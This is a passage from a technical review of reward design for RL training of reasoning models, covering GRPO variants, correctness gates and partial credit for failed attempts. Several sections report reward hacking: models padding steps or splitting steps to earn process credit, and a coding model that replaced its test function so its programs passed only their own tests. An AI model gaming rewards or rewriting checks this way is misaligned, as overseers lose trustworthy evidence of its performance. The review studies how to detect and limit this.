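| 0.40 | 0.9 | −1.73 | −0.038 |

Under Dr. GRPO with the 0.6 floor, a wrong answer in the mixed group gets −0.43. The penalty for poor working is about a third of that, and a difference of 0.01 in the judge's score has almost no effect. The designer's choice of floor also has an effect again. But Dr. GRPO doesn't change the sign of any advantage, so B's advantage is still negative under the pure product when its process score is 0.2.

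Liu, Chen and colleagues removed the division for a different reason: it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *What Broke & Why* goes further and describes a group split seven to one as getting the strongest signal and an evenly split group the weakest. This is true of the one attempt that differs from the rest, which has an advantage of magnitude 2.65, but not of the group as a whole.

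Bay and Yearick show why. When $k$ of $G$ answers are right, the complete GRPO update for a problem equals

$$\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ and $\bar{s}_-$ are the average directions in which the parameters would have to move to make the right and the wrong attempts more likely. The factor in front is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.50 for an even split of eight and 0.33 for one success, so the even split teaches more if the directions differ equally. Dr. GRPO squares the factor, which gives 0.25 and 0.11. A single success then has 44% of the effect of an even split, compared with 66% under GRPO.

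Removing the division therefore reduces judge noise but also weakens the signal from rare successes. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with groups of eight, the hardest quarter of problems reached an average success rate of 0.99 with GRPO and 0.88 with Dr. GRPO. The simulation represented each problem by a single adjustable number and used no language model, so it illustrates the formulas but doesn't test them on real reasoning.

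Basic GRPO also divides each attempt's update by the attempt's length in tokens. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead. Suppose C, the nearly correct solution, is 1,000 tokens long and D, the rambling one, is 4,000. Under a gate both get −0.99, but basic GRPO pushes down each token of C four times as hard as each token of D.

In the main experiment, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH problems with a yes-or-no reward. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO prevented this growth and substantially shortened wrong responses while maintaining reasoning performance. Because the experiment changed both divisions at once and used no process score, it is stronger evidence for the length correction than for using Dr. GRPO with gated rewards.

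Evidence on removing only the division by the standard deviation is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) found that removing it improved an 8-billion-parameter model's faithfulness in expressing uncertainty by an average of 0.06. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for format. Without the division, the model's average accuracy was 29.3%, close to GRPO's 30.2%, but it never learned the format. Its outputs were correctly formatted 0% of the time, against 76.3% with GRPO, averaged over five runs.

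They attribute the failure to instability, but a more specific explanation is possible, though they did not test it. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. When attempts tie on correctness, GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which scales a difference in format up to full strength, just as it does with judge noise. Without that division, format remains a small part of the total signal. Amplification can help when a small difference is real and hurt when it is an error.

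*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues more generally for keeping the division, which it interprets as a step size that adapts to each question. However, Liu, Dong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model than those in these tests, was also trained without it.

The optimiser can undo part of any change in scale. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that with AdamW, the usual optimiser, multiplying every reward by the same number has practically no effect, provided that training includes no penalty for drifting from a reference model. So Dr. GRPO's smaller advantages do not in themselves slow training, but the size of one group's advantages relative to another's does matter. If nearly all groups became all-correct late in training, the optimiser could scale back up the small differences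 between their process scores.

### Normalising each reward separately

Because GRPO divides only once, its advantages also don't show which rewards an attempt earned. Suppose a group has two attempts and two yes-or-no rewards. If the first attempt earns neither reward, the advantages are −1 and +1 whether the second earns one or both.

NVIDIA's GDPO, published in January 2026, normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards. With two rewards and weights $w_1$ and $w_2$:

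$$A_i = w_1\,\frac{r_{1,i} - \text{mean}(r_1)}{\text{std}(r_1)} + w_2\,\frac{r_{2,i} - \text{mean}(r_2)}{\text{std}(r_2)}$$

In the example, earning both rewards now gives +2 and earning one gives +1. GDPO then normalises the sums over the whole batch, which keeps them from growing as the designer adds more rewards.

GDPO cannot always distinguish attempts that earn different combinations of rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues give an example with three attempts in which the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so all three advantages are zero, contrary to their claim that GDPO produces nonzero advantages here.

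#### Where the gate has to go

Under GDPO, a designer has to choose whether to apply the gate before or after normalising the process score. The table gives the sums for attempts A to D with equal weights on the outcome and process rewards, before the batch step:

| Process reward | A (right, 0.9) | B (right, 0.4) | C (wrong, 0.9) | D (wrong, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +1.97 | +0.35 | −0.03 | −2.30 |
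| Gate after normalising | +1.97 | +0.35 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Gate before normalising | +2.55 | +1.20 | −1.88 | −1.88 |

Applying the gate after GDPO averages the process scores removes C's process credit, but C's high score still raises the average against which GDPO measures B. A model could then lower the credit for plain but correct solutions by writing wrong ones that score well on process.

The problem gets worse when the scores are close together. If A and C score 0.90 and B and D score 0.88, separate normalisation turns that gap of 0.02 into +1 and −1. Without a gate, B and C both end at 0, so B, which is right, ties with C, which is wrong. Their raw sums would be 0.94 and 0.45. The weight condition for sums therefore no longer guarantees that right answers rank above wrong ones. If the gate is applied after normalising, B still gets 0. If it is applied before, GDPO normalises 0.90,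 0.88, 0 and 0, and B gets +1.98.

Liu, Dong and colleagues apply the gate to the raw reward, before normalising. *PAPO* (2026) instead computes process scores only for correct attempts, normalises them among those attempts, and adds the result to the ordinary outcome advantage. Wrong attempts can't affect the comparison between correct ones, but A gets +2 and B gets 0 whenever A's process score is higher, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.01.

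GDPO does not solve the problem of all-correct groups either. The outcome term is zero in these groups, so the last attempt gets $-1.73\,w_2$ whether its score is 0.89 or 0.4. However, normalization does not cancel the weight as it does in GRPO, so a designer can at least limit the effect by choosing a small $w_2$. This also makes the process term less likely to outweigh a correct answer in mixed groups.

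#### Results

In the tool-calling experiment, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GDPO's gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. These are averages over five runs, which makes them more reliable than most results in this area.

A second experiment tested GDPO with and without a gate. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model earned one point for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The gated version paid the second point only if the answer was correct. The last column averages the published accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

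| Length reward | Method | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| Ungated | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| Ungated | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| Gated | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
| Gated | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

With GRPO, the gate relaxed the length limit without raising average accuracy, but with GDPO it raised the average by 1.4 points, so the benefit of a gate can depend on the training algorithm. This experiment provides little evidence about a gate on a noisy judge's score, because a program counts the tokens exactly.

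The experiment also showed that changing reward weights can have little effect. Under GRPO, lowering the weight of the ungated length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by only 0.4 and 0.2 points. Brevity was so much easier to learn than correctness that the model still optimized for the length reward. With the gate, lowering the weight steadily relaxed the length limit, as intended.

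On coding tasks with a length reward that depended on passing every test, GDPO's pass rate was higher than GRPO's on all four test sets, by 1.1 to 3.3 points. With a third reward for running without errors, the two methods had nearly the same pass rates, but GDPO's programs had slightly fewer bugs and its responses exceeded the length limit less often.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, compared the two algorithms on a different coding reward with seven parts, including a speed bonus gated on passing every test. Averaged over four benchmarks, the pass rates were:

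| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3 billion | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7 billion | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

GDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO only on the largest model. Hu and colleagues had an interest in the outcome because CorrGRPO is their own method, but their results suggest that GDPO's advantage depends on the rewards and the model.

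CorrGRPO keeps the sum of the raw rewards but divides by the square root of the sum of all correlations between the reward parts, instead of GRPO's standard deviation of the total. Each part's correlation with itself counts as 1. This helps with gates in a way that Hu and colleagues do not discuss. In an all-correct group, only the process part varies, so the divisor is 1. The last attempt then gets −0.15 for a score of 0.4 and −0.003 for 0.89, the same as under Dr. GRPO.

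### Advantages for individual steps

*MemCalib* (2026) explains that GDPO, like GRPO, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it cannot single out a bad step either. Tokens that all attempts share get no useful signal. Fontana and colleagues show that when every attempt in a group opens with the same words, the advantages on those words sum to zero. If training divides by response length, they instead leave a remainder that depends on which attempts were short.

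The process-reward version of GRPO from *DeepSeekMath* makes finer distinctions, because it sums the normalised scores of each step and all later ones. *SocialRL* (2026) does the same for the turns of a conversation, with a discount $\gamma$ on later rewards. Combining such a sum with a gate can go badly wrong. In the pen problem, gating the step scores on a correct answer sets all four scores of the near miss to 0. The four attempts contain ten steps, and only the four steps of the full solution now keep a score of 1. A score of 0 becomes −0.82 after normalising, which gives these advantages:

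| Step of the near miss | Without a gate | With gated step scores |
|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | +0.44 | −3.27 |
| 84 − 15 = 69 | −0.22 | −2.45 |
| 69 ÷ 3 = 23 | −0.87 | −1.63 |
| 23 − 5 = 17 | −1.53 | −0.82 |

The gate reverses the pattern. It discourages the correct first step most, because that step has the most zeros after it, and the mistake least. Discounting later scores reduces the effect, but even with $\gamma = 0$ all four steps get −0.82, so the mistake is penalized no more than the other steps.

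One way to avoid this is to give failed attempts only their outcome advantage and normalise step scores among the correct attempts, as PAPO does for whole attempts. Step scores could then distinguish the full solution from the lucky guess without further penalising the near miss. Gated-BEPO, the method for shopping and household agents, lets steps in failed attempts receive positive credit, but its gate checks for evidence rather than a correct answer.

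## Giving partial credit when every attempt fails

When every attempt at a problem is wrong, a correctness gate sets every reward to zero. A solution that fails in its last line then has no effect on training, just like a page of nonsense. On hard problems this happens most of the time, which is too often to be a minor drawback of the protection a gate offers. Agrawal and colleagues counted the problems on which a model had no successful attempt, before and after one pass through the training problems with an outcome reward. DAPO-MATH is the harder of the two problem sets.

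| Model size | Problems | Before training | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

Training reduced the smaller model's share of unsolved MATH problems by only an eighth, and the larger model's by even less. If training also penalises drifting from a reference model, an unsolved problem affects the model only through that penalty, which moves the model back towards its starting point.

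The count makes some problems look more hopeless than they are. These training runs used eight attempts per problem, so a model that succeeds 5% of the time would still fail all eight in most groups. The smaller model also had to finish within 512 tokens, and some of its attempts may have failed only because they reached that limit. The shares of problems where every attempt failed fell even without partial credit, presumably because skills learned on solvable problems carried over.

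Rewarding failed attempts according to a process score can teach the model to imitate the wrong one, as probably happened with ReCode's soft gate. In an all-fail group, where every attempt is wrong, that score alone determines the ranking.

### Using step scores only in all-fail groups

VeriGate, the method of Agrawal and colleagues, turns ReCode's gate around. ReCode counts the process score when an answer is right, while VeriGate uses a PRM only when every answer in the group is wrong. It handles each group as follows:

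1. The verifier gives each attempt a 1 or a 0.
2. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses ordinary GRPO and ignores the PRM.
3. If every answer is right, the group has no effect.
4. If every answer is wrong, the PRM scores each step, and each step receives the sum of its own score and all later ones.
5. Training subtracts the average of these sums over all steps in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

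If $r_{i,k}$ is the PRM's score for step $k$ of attempt $i$, which has $S_i$ steps, the sum and the advantage are

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \text{mean}(c)}{\text{std}(c)}$$

Suppose a group contains only the near miss and the nonsense attempt from the pen problem, and the PRM gives 0.95 to correct steps and 0.10 to bad ones:

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Advantage |
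|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 12 = 84 | 0.95 | 2.95 | +1.54 |
| 84 − 15 = 69 | 0.95 | 2.00 | +0.69 |
| 69 ÷ 3 = 23 | 0.95 | 1.05 | −0.17 |
| 23 − 5 = 17 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.03 |
| 7 + 12 + 15 + 3 + 5 = 42 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −1.03 |

A correctness gate would make all five advantages zero. VeriGate encourages the correct opening and discourages both bad steps. It also slightly discourages the correct third step, because little of value follows it.

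#### Accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues report average gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. These figures average the relative gains on six benchmarks, so solving three AIME problems instead of two counts as a 50% gain. Average accuracy rose by 3.0 percentage points for the smaller model (from 24.8% to 27.8%) and by 1.6 for the larger (from 42.0% to 43.6%).

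The table gives the smaller model's accuracy with several variants. "PRM product" means that the product of the step scores replaces the outcome reward.

| Reward | AMC | MATH500 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, outcome only | 15.1% | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Dr. GRPO, outcome only | 15.7% | 44.4% | 26.6% |
| PRM product, every group | 3.6% | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| PRM product, all-fail groups only | 25.3% | 39.6% | 26.7% |
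| VeriGate's step credit, every group | 7.2% | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| VeriGate without the forward sum | 21.7% | 38.4% | 25.3% |
| VeriGate | 27.7% | 41.6% | 27.8% |

The restriction to all-fail groups has the largest effect. It raises the PRM product by almost 17 points and VeriGate's own step credit by 6, while the forward sum adds 2.5. The evidence that VeriGate beats outcome rewards is weaker. More than two thirds of its gain over GRPO comes from AMC, and on the other five benchmarks Dr. GRPO, which uses no PRM, averages about one point more than VeriGate.

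The paper also claims that VeriGate reduces the share of unsolved problems faster than GRPO, but it gives no figures, and the graph it cites plots something else. A separate run used only the 2,969 MATH problems that the smaller model still failed after ordinary training. Average benchmark accuracy was 24.7% with VeriGate and 14.9% with GRPO, although the models still solved almost none of the training problems. Partial credit can apparently improve a model's reasoning even if the model still can't solve the hardest problems. But the paper gives no score for the model before training, so part of the gap may be due to GRPO making the model worse.

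#### Reward hacking and the invariance claim

To test for reward hacking, Agrawal and colleagues scored the trained models' answers with the PRM used in training and with another, Math-Shepherd. The model trained on the PRM product averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on Math-Shepherd. The model trained with VeriGate averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it had learned less that was specific to one scorer. Both models were right less than 2% of the time, so the better scores did not come with more correct answers.

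The paper explains this resistance with a proof that the advantages stay the same if every forward sum in a group changes from $c$ to $ac + b$, with the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ throughout. The algebra is correct, but it offers little protection because a model learns a trick when some attempts in a group use it and others do not, and the proof does not cover that case. GRPO also cancels any uniform shift or rescaling of the rewards it compares, and this did not prevent reward hacking with the PRM product.

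The proof also covers only the sums, not the step scores in them. If a style raises every step score by 0.1, the first sum rises by 0.4 in a four-step attempt and by 1.0 in a ten-step attempt. The advantages therefore change even when every attempt adopts the style.

The larger problem is that the forward sum favours longer attempts whenever step scores are positive. If we replace the nonsense attempt in the example with a copy of the near miss that starts with six empty steps, each scored 0.95, the empty steps get advantages between +1.88 and +0.13. Every real step in both attempts gets a negative advantage, from −0.23 for 7 × 12 = 84 to −1.28 for the mistake. Normalising the scores before adding them, as *DeepSeekMath* does, would lower the first empty step's advantage from +1.88 to +1.22 but would not remove the incentive to add empty steps.

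When Agrawal and colleagues trained on the PRM product, incorrect answers with high PRM scores were longer than other incorrect answers. They do not report lengths for VeriGate. The 512-token limit left the smaller model little room for padding, so a designer who allows longer responses should track the number of steps.

### Crediting the part before the first error

A PRM's score for a step is hard to check, because nobody knows whether 0.7 is the right number. But the first wrong step in a solution has a definite location, and benchmarks such as ProcessBench measure how well a PRM finds it. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the PRM only to locate the first error. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), credits the part of a failed attempt before that error and penalises the rest. PURE, by contrast, also gives the worst score to the correct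 steps before a mistake.

Failed attempts usually contain some correct steps that can be credited. In 3,000 failed attempts from training, 88% had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34% of the steps. Liu and colleagues also tested whether such openings were useful. They took 32 attempts at each of the 30 problems in AIME 2025, cut the failed ones off before the first error, and had the model continue 32 times from each opening. This produced at least one correct solution to eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts.

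The test makes the openings look better than they are, since a problem with 32 failed attempts could get 1,024 continuations. A model with a 0.3% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row 91% of the time, but over 1,024 attempts it would succeed at least once 95% of the time.

#### The formula

VPPO first gives token $t$ of attempt $i$ the value

$$a_{i,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ \alpha & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token is in the credited opening} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

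The main experiments used $\alpha = 0.5$. Training then averages the token values within each attempt, averages the results over the group, and subtracts this group average from every token's value. It does not divide by the standard deviation, because the differences between attempts can be tiny.

The table applies this to the pen problem, assuming that the near miss has four steps of equal length and that VPPO credits its whole correct opening. The all-fail group contains only the near miss and the nonsense attempt. The mixed group also contains the full solution and the lucky guess.

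| Tokens | All-fail group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss, three correct steps | +0.31 | −0.09 |
| Near miss, mistaken step | −0.19 | −0.59 |
| Nonsense | −0.19 | −0.59 |
| Full solution and lucky guess | | +0.41 |

Unlike VeriGate, VPPO also changes the advantages in mixed groups, where some attempts succeed and others fail. Dr. GRPO would give every step of the near miss an advantage of −0.5, whereas VPPO barely penalizes its correct steps. For Qwen3-4B, which had already learned to follow instructions, Liu and colleagues raised any negative advantage on a correct opening to zero.

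An example from the VPPO paper shows why this might help a model find different solutions. Two attempts at a limit problem use different methods, L'Hôpital's rule and a series expansion, and the second contains an error where it combines terms. An outcome reward discourages the whole approach, while VPPO discourages only the part from the error onwards.

#### Results

Liu and colleagues trained three models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives, as percentages, their average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, then their pass@128 on two years of AIME. Pass@128 is the chance that at least one of 128 attempts is right.

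| Model | GRPO | GRPO without the division | VPPO | Pass@128, GRPO | Pass@128, VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 35.4 | 49.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 | 59.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.3 | 44.8 | 68.1 | 70.6 |

GRPO without the division is the fairer comparison, and VPPO beats it by 1.0 to 1.5 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model, three quarters of that lead comes from one competition, where accuracy rose from 6.7% to 12.9%.

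On AIME, VPPO raised pass@1 over ordinary GRPO by 2.0 points for Qwen3-4B-Base and by 1.4 for the other two models. The gains were larger at higher $k$ for the two base models, but on Qwen3-4B, VPPO did slightly worse than GRPO at pass@8 and pass@16. At pass@128, a method designed to maximise pass@$k$ beat VPPO only on Qwen3-4B-Base, and its pass@1 was lower than VPPO's on all three models. Partial credit for correct openings thus seems to preserve alternative approaches without making the typical attempt worse.

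Qwen3-4B-Base had nearly the same average accuracy with $\alpha$ at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 (35.3% or 35.4%), but only 33.0% at 0.9, which is below GRPO. When a good opening earns almost as much reward as a right answer, finishing the solution adds too little reward.

Liu and colleagues also prove that credit for correct openings can greatly speed up learning in a simplified setting. A model chooses between two steps $H$ times, and only one sequence of choices leads to the right answer. If the model starts by choosing at random, it needs at least on the order of $2^H/H$ attempts to learn from an outcome reward. With credit for the correct opening, the number of attempts grows only slightly faster than $H$. The proof assumes that the scorer always locates the error correctly, and real problems, unlike this setting, usually have more than one solution.

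#### When the scorer misplaces the error

Liu and colleagues treat the first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 as the error. On 1,700 failed solutions from ProcessBench, this rule found the right step 63.2% of the time. It chose too early a step in 25.0% of cases and too late a step in 7.3%, and it found no error in the remaining 4.5%. On 300 attempts from VPPO's own training, it agreed with OpenAI's o1 model about as often as it found the right step on ProcessBench.

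Ending the credited opening too late rewards a mistake, which is the only harm the paper counts. Ending it too early also does harm, because it puts correct steps in the penalised part. Those steps get a lower advantage than they would without partial credit, since the credit for openings raises the group's mean. Attempts that recover from a mistake and later fail for another reason also lose credit for the recovery.

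The model can also exploit how VPPO divides a solution into steps. The prompt asks for numbered steps, and everything before the first wrong step earns credit. If the model splits a large flawed step into small ones, most of its text moves into the credited part. In one published example, a model took 26 steps to solve a problem that another version solved in four.

Liu and colleagues responded by withholding credit from the end of the opening, for as many tokens as the problem statement contains. Average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%, and the number of steps grew more slowly. They acknowledge that there is no principled reason for this cut-off, which can leave a short correct opening with no credit.

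### Grading each failed attempt as a whole

Partial credit can also be a single score for each failed attempt. This is easier to add to existing training code, but correct opening steps again get the same advantage as the error that follows them.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, calculate this number without a PRM. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first solves each training problem. A program extracts a list of milestones from its reasoning and another from each of the smaller model's attempts. In mathematics the milestones are formulas and variable assignments, in science they are pairs such as a verb and its object, and in everyday reasoning they track what happens to people and things. The process score compares the two lists:

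$$p = \frac{2m}{n_{\text{student}} + n_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the longest sequence of milestones that appears in both lists in the same order, and the two $n$ are the lengths of the lists. Extra milestones lower the score, which discourages padding. The reward is

$$R = f \times (c + 0.5\,p)$$

where $f$ is 1 if the format is valid and 0 if not. The gate covers format but not correctness, so a wrong answer can earn up to 0.5. Li and colleagues chose this deliberately to keep a training signal early on, when most answers are wrong. A right answer in a valid format earns at least 1 and always ranks first.

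If the teacher solves the pen problem in the usual four equations, the near miss matches three of them and earns a reward of 0.375. A correct solution that divides by 3 before subtracting has five equations and matches only two of the teacher's, but it still earns 1.22.

SPEAR raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 1.9 to 2.3 points across two student models, with 8 and 4 billion parameters, and three training algorithms. The gains were smallest on questions about everyday knowledge, where milestones are hardest to define. The main comparison is with rewards that do not use the teacher's reasoning. The gain therefore shows that the teacher's milestones are useful, but not that rewarding them in failed attempts is better than rewarding them only in successful ones.

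Liu and colleagues tested two other single-number rewards, and both did worse than VPPO. A weighted sum of the average PRM score and the outcome did worse than GRPO on all three models. RTS, an earlier method that gives failed attempts more reward the later their first error comes, beat GRPO only on Qwen3-4B, by 0.2 points. With the published constants, RTS gives a failed attempt at most 0.00005. That is negligible compared with the reward for a right answer, but when every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scales the tiny differences between rewards up to the size of ordinary advantages.

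#### Distance from the target

In some tasks a program can measure how far a wrong answer is from the right one. The number puzzle Countdown seems well suited to a proximity reward based on this distance. For example, if the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 20 and the target is 96, one solution is (20 − 8) × (5 + 3).

Suppose the target is 96. The attempt 20 × 5 − 8 + 3 = 95 misses by 1, while (20 − 8) × 5 + 3 = 63 misses by 33 but has the right first step. Under a proximity reward, the first attempt scores higher, although nothing in it leads to the solution. If training keeps rewarding expressions that land close to the target, the model may also try fewer kinds of expression, which makes the exact answer to this puzzle harder to find. The score is exact and takes little compute, but it measures progress only where nearby answers come from similar working.

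### Separate bands for right and wrong answers

A designer can instead accept an unreliable score and limit its effect. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, do this with a method called HERO. A reward model gives each complete response a score $s$, and HERO rescales the scores separately for right and wrong answers:

$$R = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is wrong} \\[2ex] 1 - \beta + 2\beta\,\dfrac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} & \text{if the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

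The minimum and maximum come from the attempts in the group that received the same verdict. Tao and colleagues set $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$ for problems with easily checked answers, so wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones between 0.95 and 1.05. They used 0.1 for other problems. The two ranges cannot overlap as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1.

The bands ensure that right answers get higher rewards than wrong ones in a mixed group, but they don't limit the advantages in an all-fail group, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four wrong answers have scores of 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3. HERO rescales these to evenly spaced rewards from −0.05 to 0.05, and GRPO then produces advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 2.000, 2.001, 2.002 and 2.003 would give the same advantages, as would a band four times as wide. Dropping the division,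 as Dr. GRPO does, would keep the advantages in this example within ±0.05.

HERO also multiplies all the rewards in a group by a common weight, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. The standard GRPO formula would cancel this weight too, so it matters only if training applies it after dividing by the group's standard deviation or skips that division.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. The first column shows the average score on four ordinary mathematics benchmarks. The second shows accuracy on problems whose answers are hard to check by rule, apparently the 250 problems in HardVerify-Math.

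| Reward | Ordinary benchmarks | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 56.4% | 57.2% |
| Verifier only | 58.3% | 61.0% |
| Best weighted sum of the two | 58.7% | 61.4% |
| Bands, with only wrong answers graded | 61.4% | 68.4% |
| Bands, with both graded | 62.0% | 73.2% |

Grading only the wrong answers produced most of the gain, which supports giving partial credit. On an 8-billion-parameter model from another family, HERO raised the ordinary average from 37.6% to 40.1%, but accuracy on HardVerify-Math fell from 31.6% to 28.4%.

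Some of the answers that are marked wrong but earn partial credit may be correct. Tao and colleagues tested rule-based verifiers on 750 responses to problems that are hard to check. One verifier accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers, and a better one accepted 68.4%. When a verifier rejects this many correct answers, a score within the lower band can give them some of the credit they should have received.

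The reward model is too unreliable to use alone. When Tao and colleagues trained with it on problems that are hard to check, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to almost zero. In groups with both right and wrong answers, a right answer outscored a wrong one about 79% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but it doesn't measure how well the model ranks wrong answers against each other, which is what all-fail groups require.

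### Changing the problem instead

The alternatives to partial credit leave the reward unchanged and make success more likely. One is to add the first steps of a known solution to the question as a hint, and another is to use an easier version of the question. If a hint raises the chance of success from 1% to 20%, the share of groups of eight in which every attempt fails drops from 92% to 17%. Every reward still comes from the verifier, so there is no PRM for the model to exploit. Sampling more attempts is less efficient, because at a 1% success rate even a group of 64 fails completely more than half the time.

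Hints require someone to supply a correct partial solution, and the model practises only the steps that come after it. The model may do well with a hint and still be unable to start the problem alone, so hints should get shorter as training proceeds. In the H²R experiments, training with hints did help a model on a small set of test problems given without hints.

Liu and colleagues describe the correct opening of a failed attempt as a hint the model has written for itself. They propose storing such openings and training the model to continue from them, but have not tested this. The method would combine the two approaches, because the PRM would select the starting point and the verifier would check the result.

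If worked solutions or easier versions with known answers are available, changing the problems is the safer first choice. Partial credit is more useful when there is only a final answer to check against and the model often begins well, as with the 88% of failures that contained a correct step. The credit should then depend on something that can be tested separately, such as a program's check of each step or a PRM's accuracy at finding the first error. If attempts go wrong from the first line, there is no correct opening to credit, and the model needs easier problems before it can learn from these.

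## Checking for the reward hacking that a gate does not stop

Training raises the measured reward, and a designer needs to know whether the model also got better at the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal account of how the two can come apart. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average measured reward and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

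$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

so that the rewards rank the two policies in opposite orders.

One example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with one point of true reward for each. If the measured reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms even though its true reward is lower, so the pair of reward functions is hackable. If the measured reward counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists as long as the robot either always or never cleans a given room. A reversal is possible again if the robot can choose at random whether to clean a room. Always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the bedroom nine times in ten earns a measured reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, while cleaning only the attic earns 1.0 on both.

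Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, two rewards avoid a reversal only if they rank every policy alike or one of them is constant. Language models are stochastic policies, and a process bonus is meant to change how policies rank, so a reward with such a bonus is always hackable in principle when accuracy is the true reward. For example, the tidy model earned a higher reward under $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$ than an untidy one that was right more often.

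The definition is deliberately strict. It covers any reversal that exists, whether or not training would lead to it. Under the more practical test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), training counts as reward hacking only if the trained model has a lower true reward than a base policy, such as the model before training. But a model that starts at 40% accuracy and ends at 50% passes this test even if an outcome reward would have taken it to 80%. A designer therefore needs to compare the trained model with both the starting model and a model trained on outcomes alone.

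### What gets past a gate

Accepting a wrong answer does more harm under a gated reward than under an outcome reward. Suppose the verifier accepts attempt C, which has good working but the wrong answer. Under $c(0.6 + 0.4p)$, C earns 0.96, the same as A and more than B, which has the right answer but poor working and earns 0.76. With an outcome reward, all three would earn the same.

A verifier's false positives matter most on hard problems. If a verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model is right 10% of the time, the share is 31%, and at 1% it is 83%. These figures assume that the errors are random. The share of accepted answers that are wrong rises if the model learns which wrong answers the verifier accepts.

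*Steering RL Training*, which compares ways to prevent reward hacking, gives an example of such learning in a 4-billion-parameter model trained on coding problems. The training environment had a deliberate flaw that let a submitted program replace the function that tested it. The prompt named the function but did not mention the flaw. Before training, the model tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of attempts. It learned to do so within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and afterwards 79% of its programs passed only the tests they had supplied themselves. Another 14% solved the problem but also replaced the tests.

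This environment had no reward for reasoning. If it had included a gated reasoning reward, every program in that 79% would have qualified for it, because each had passed the check that opens the gate.

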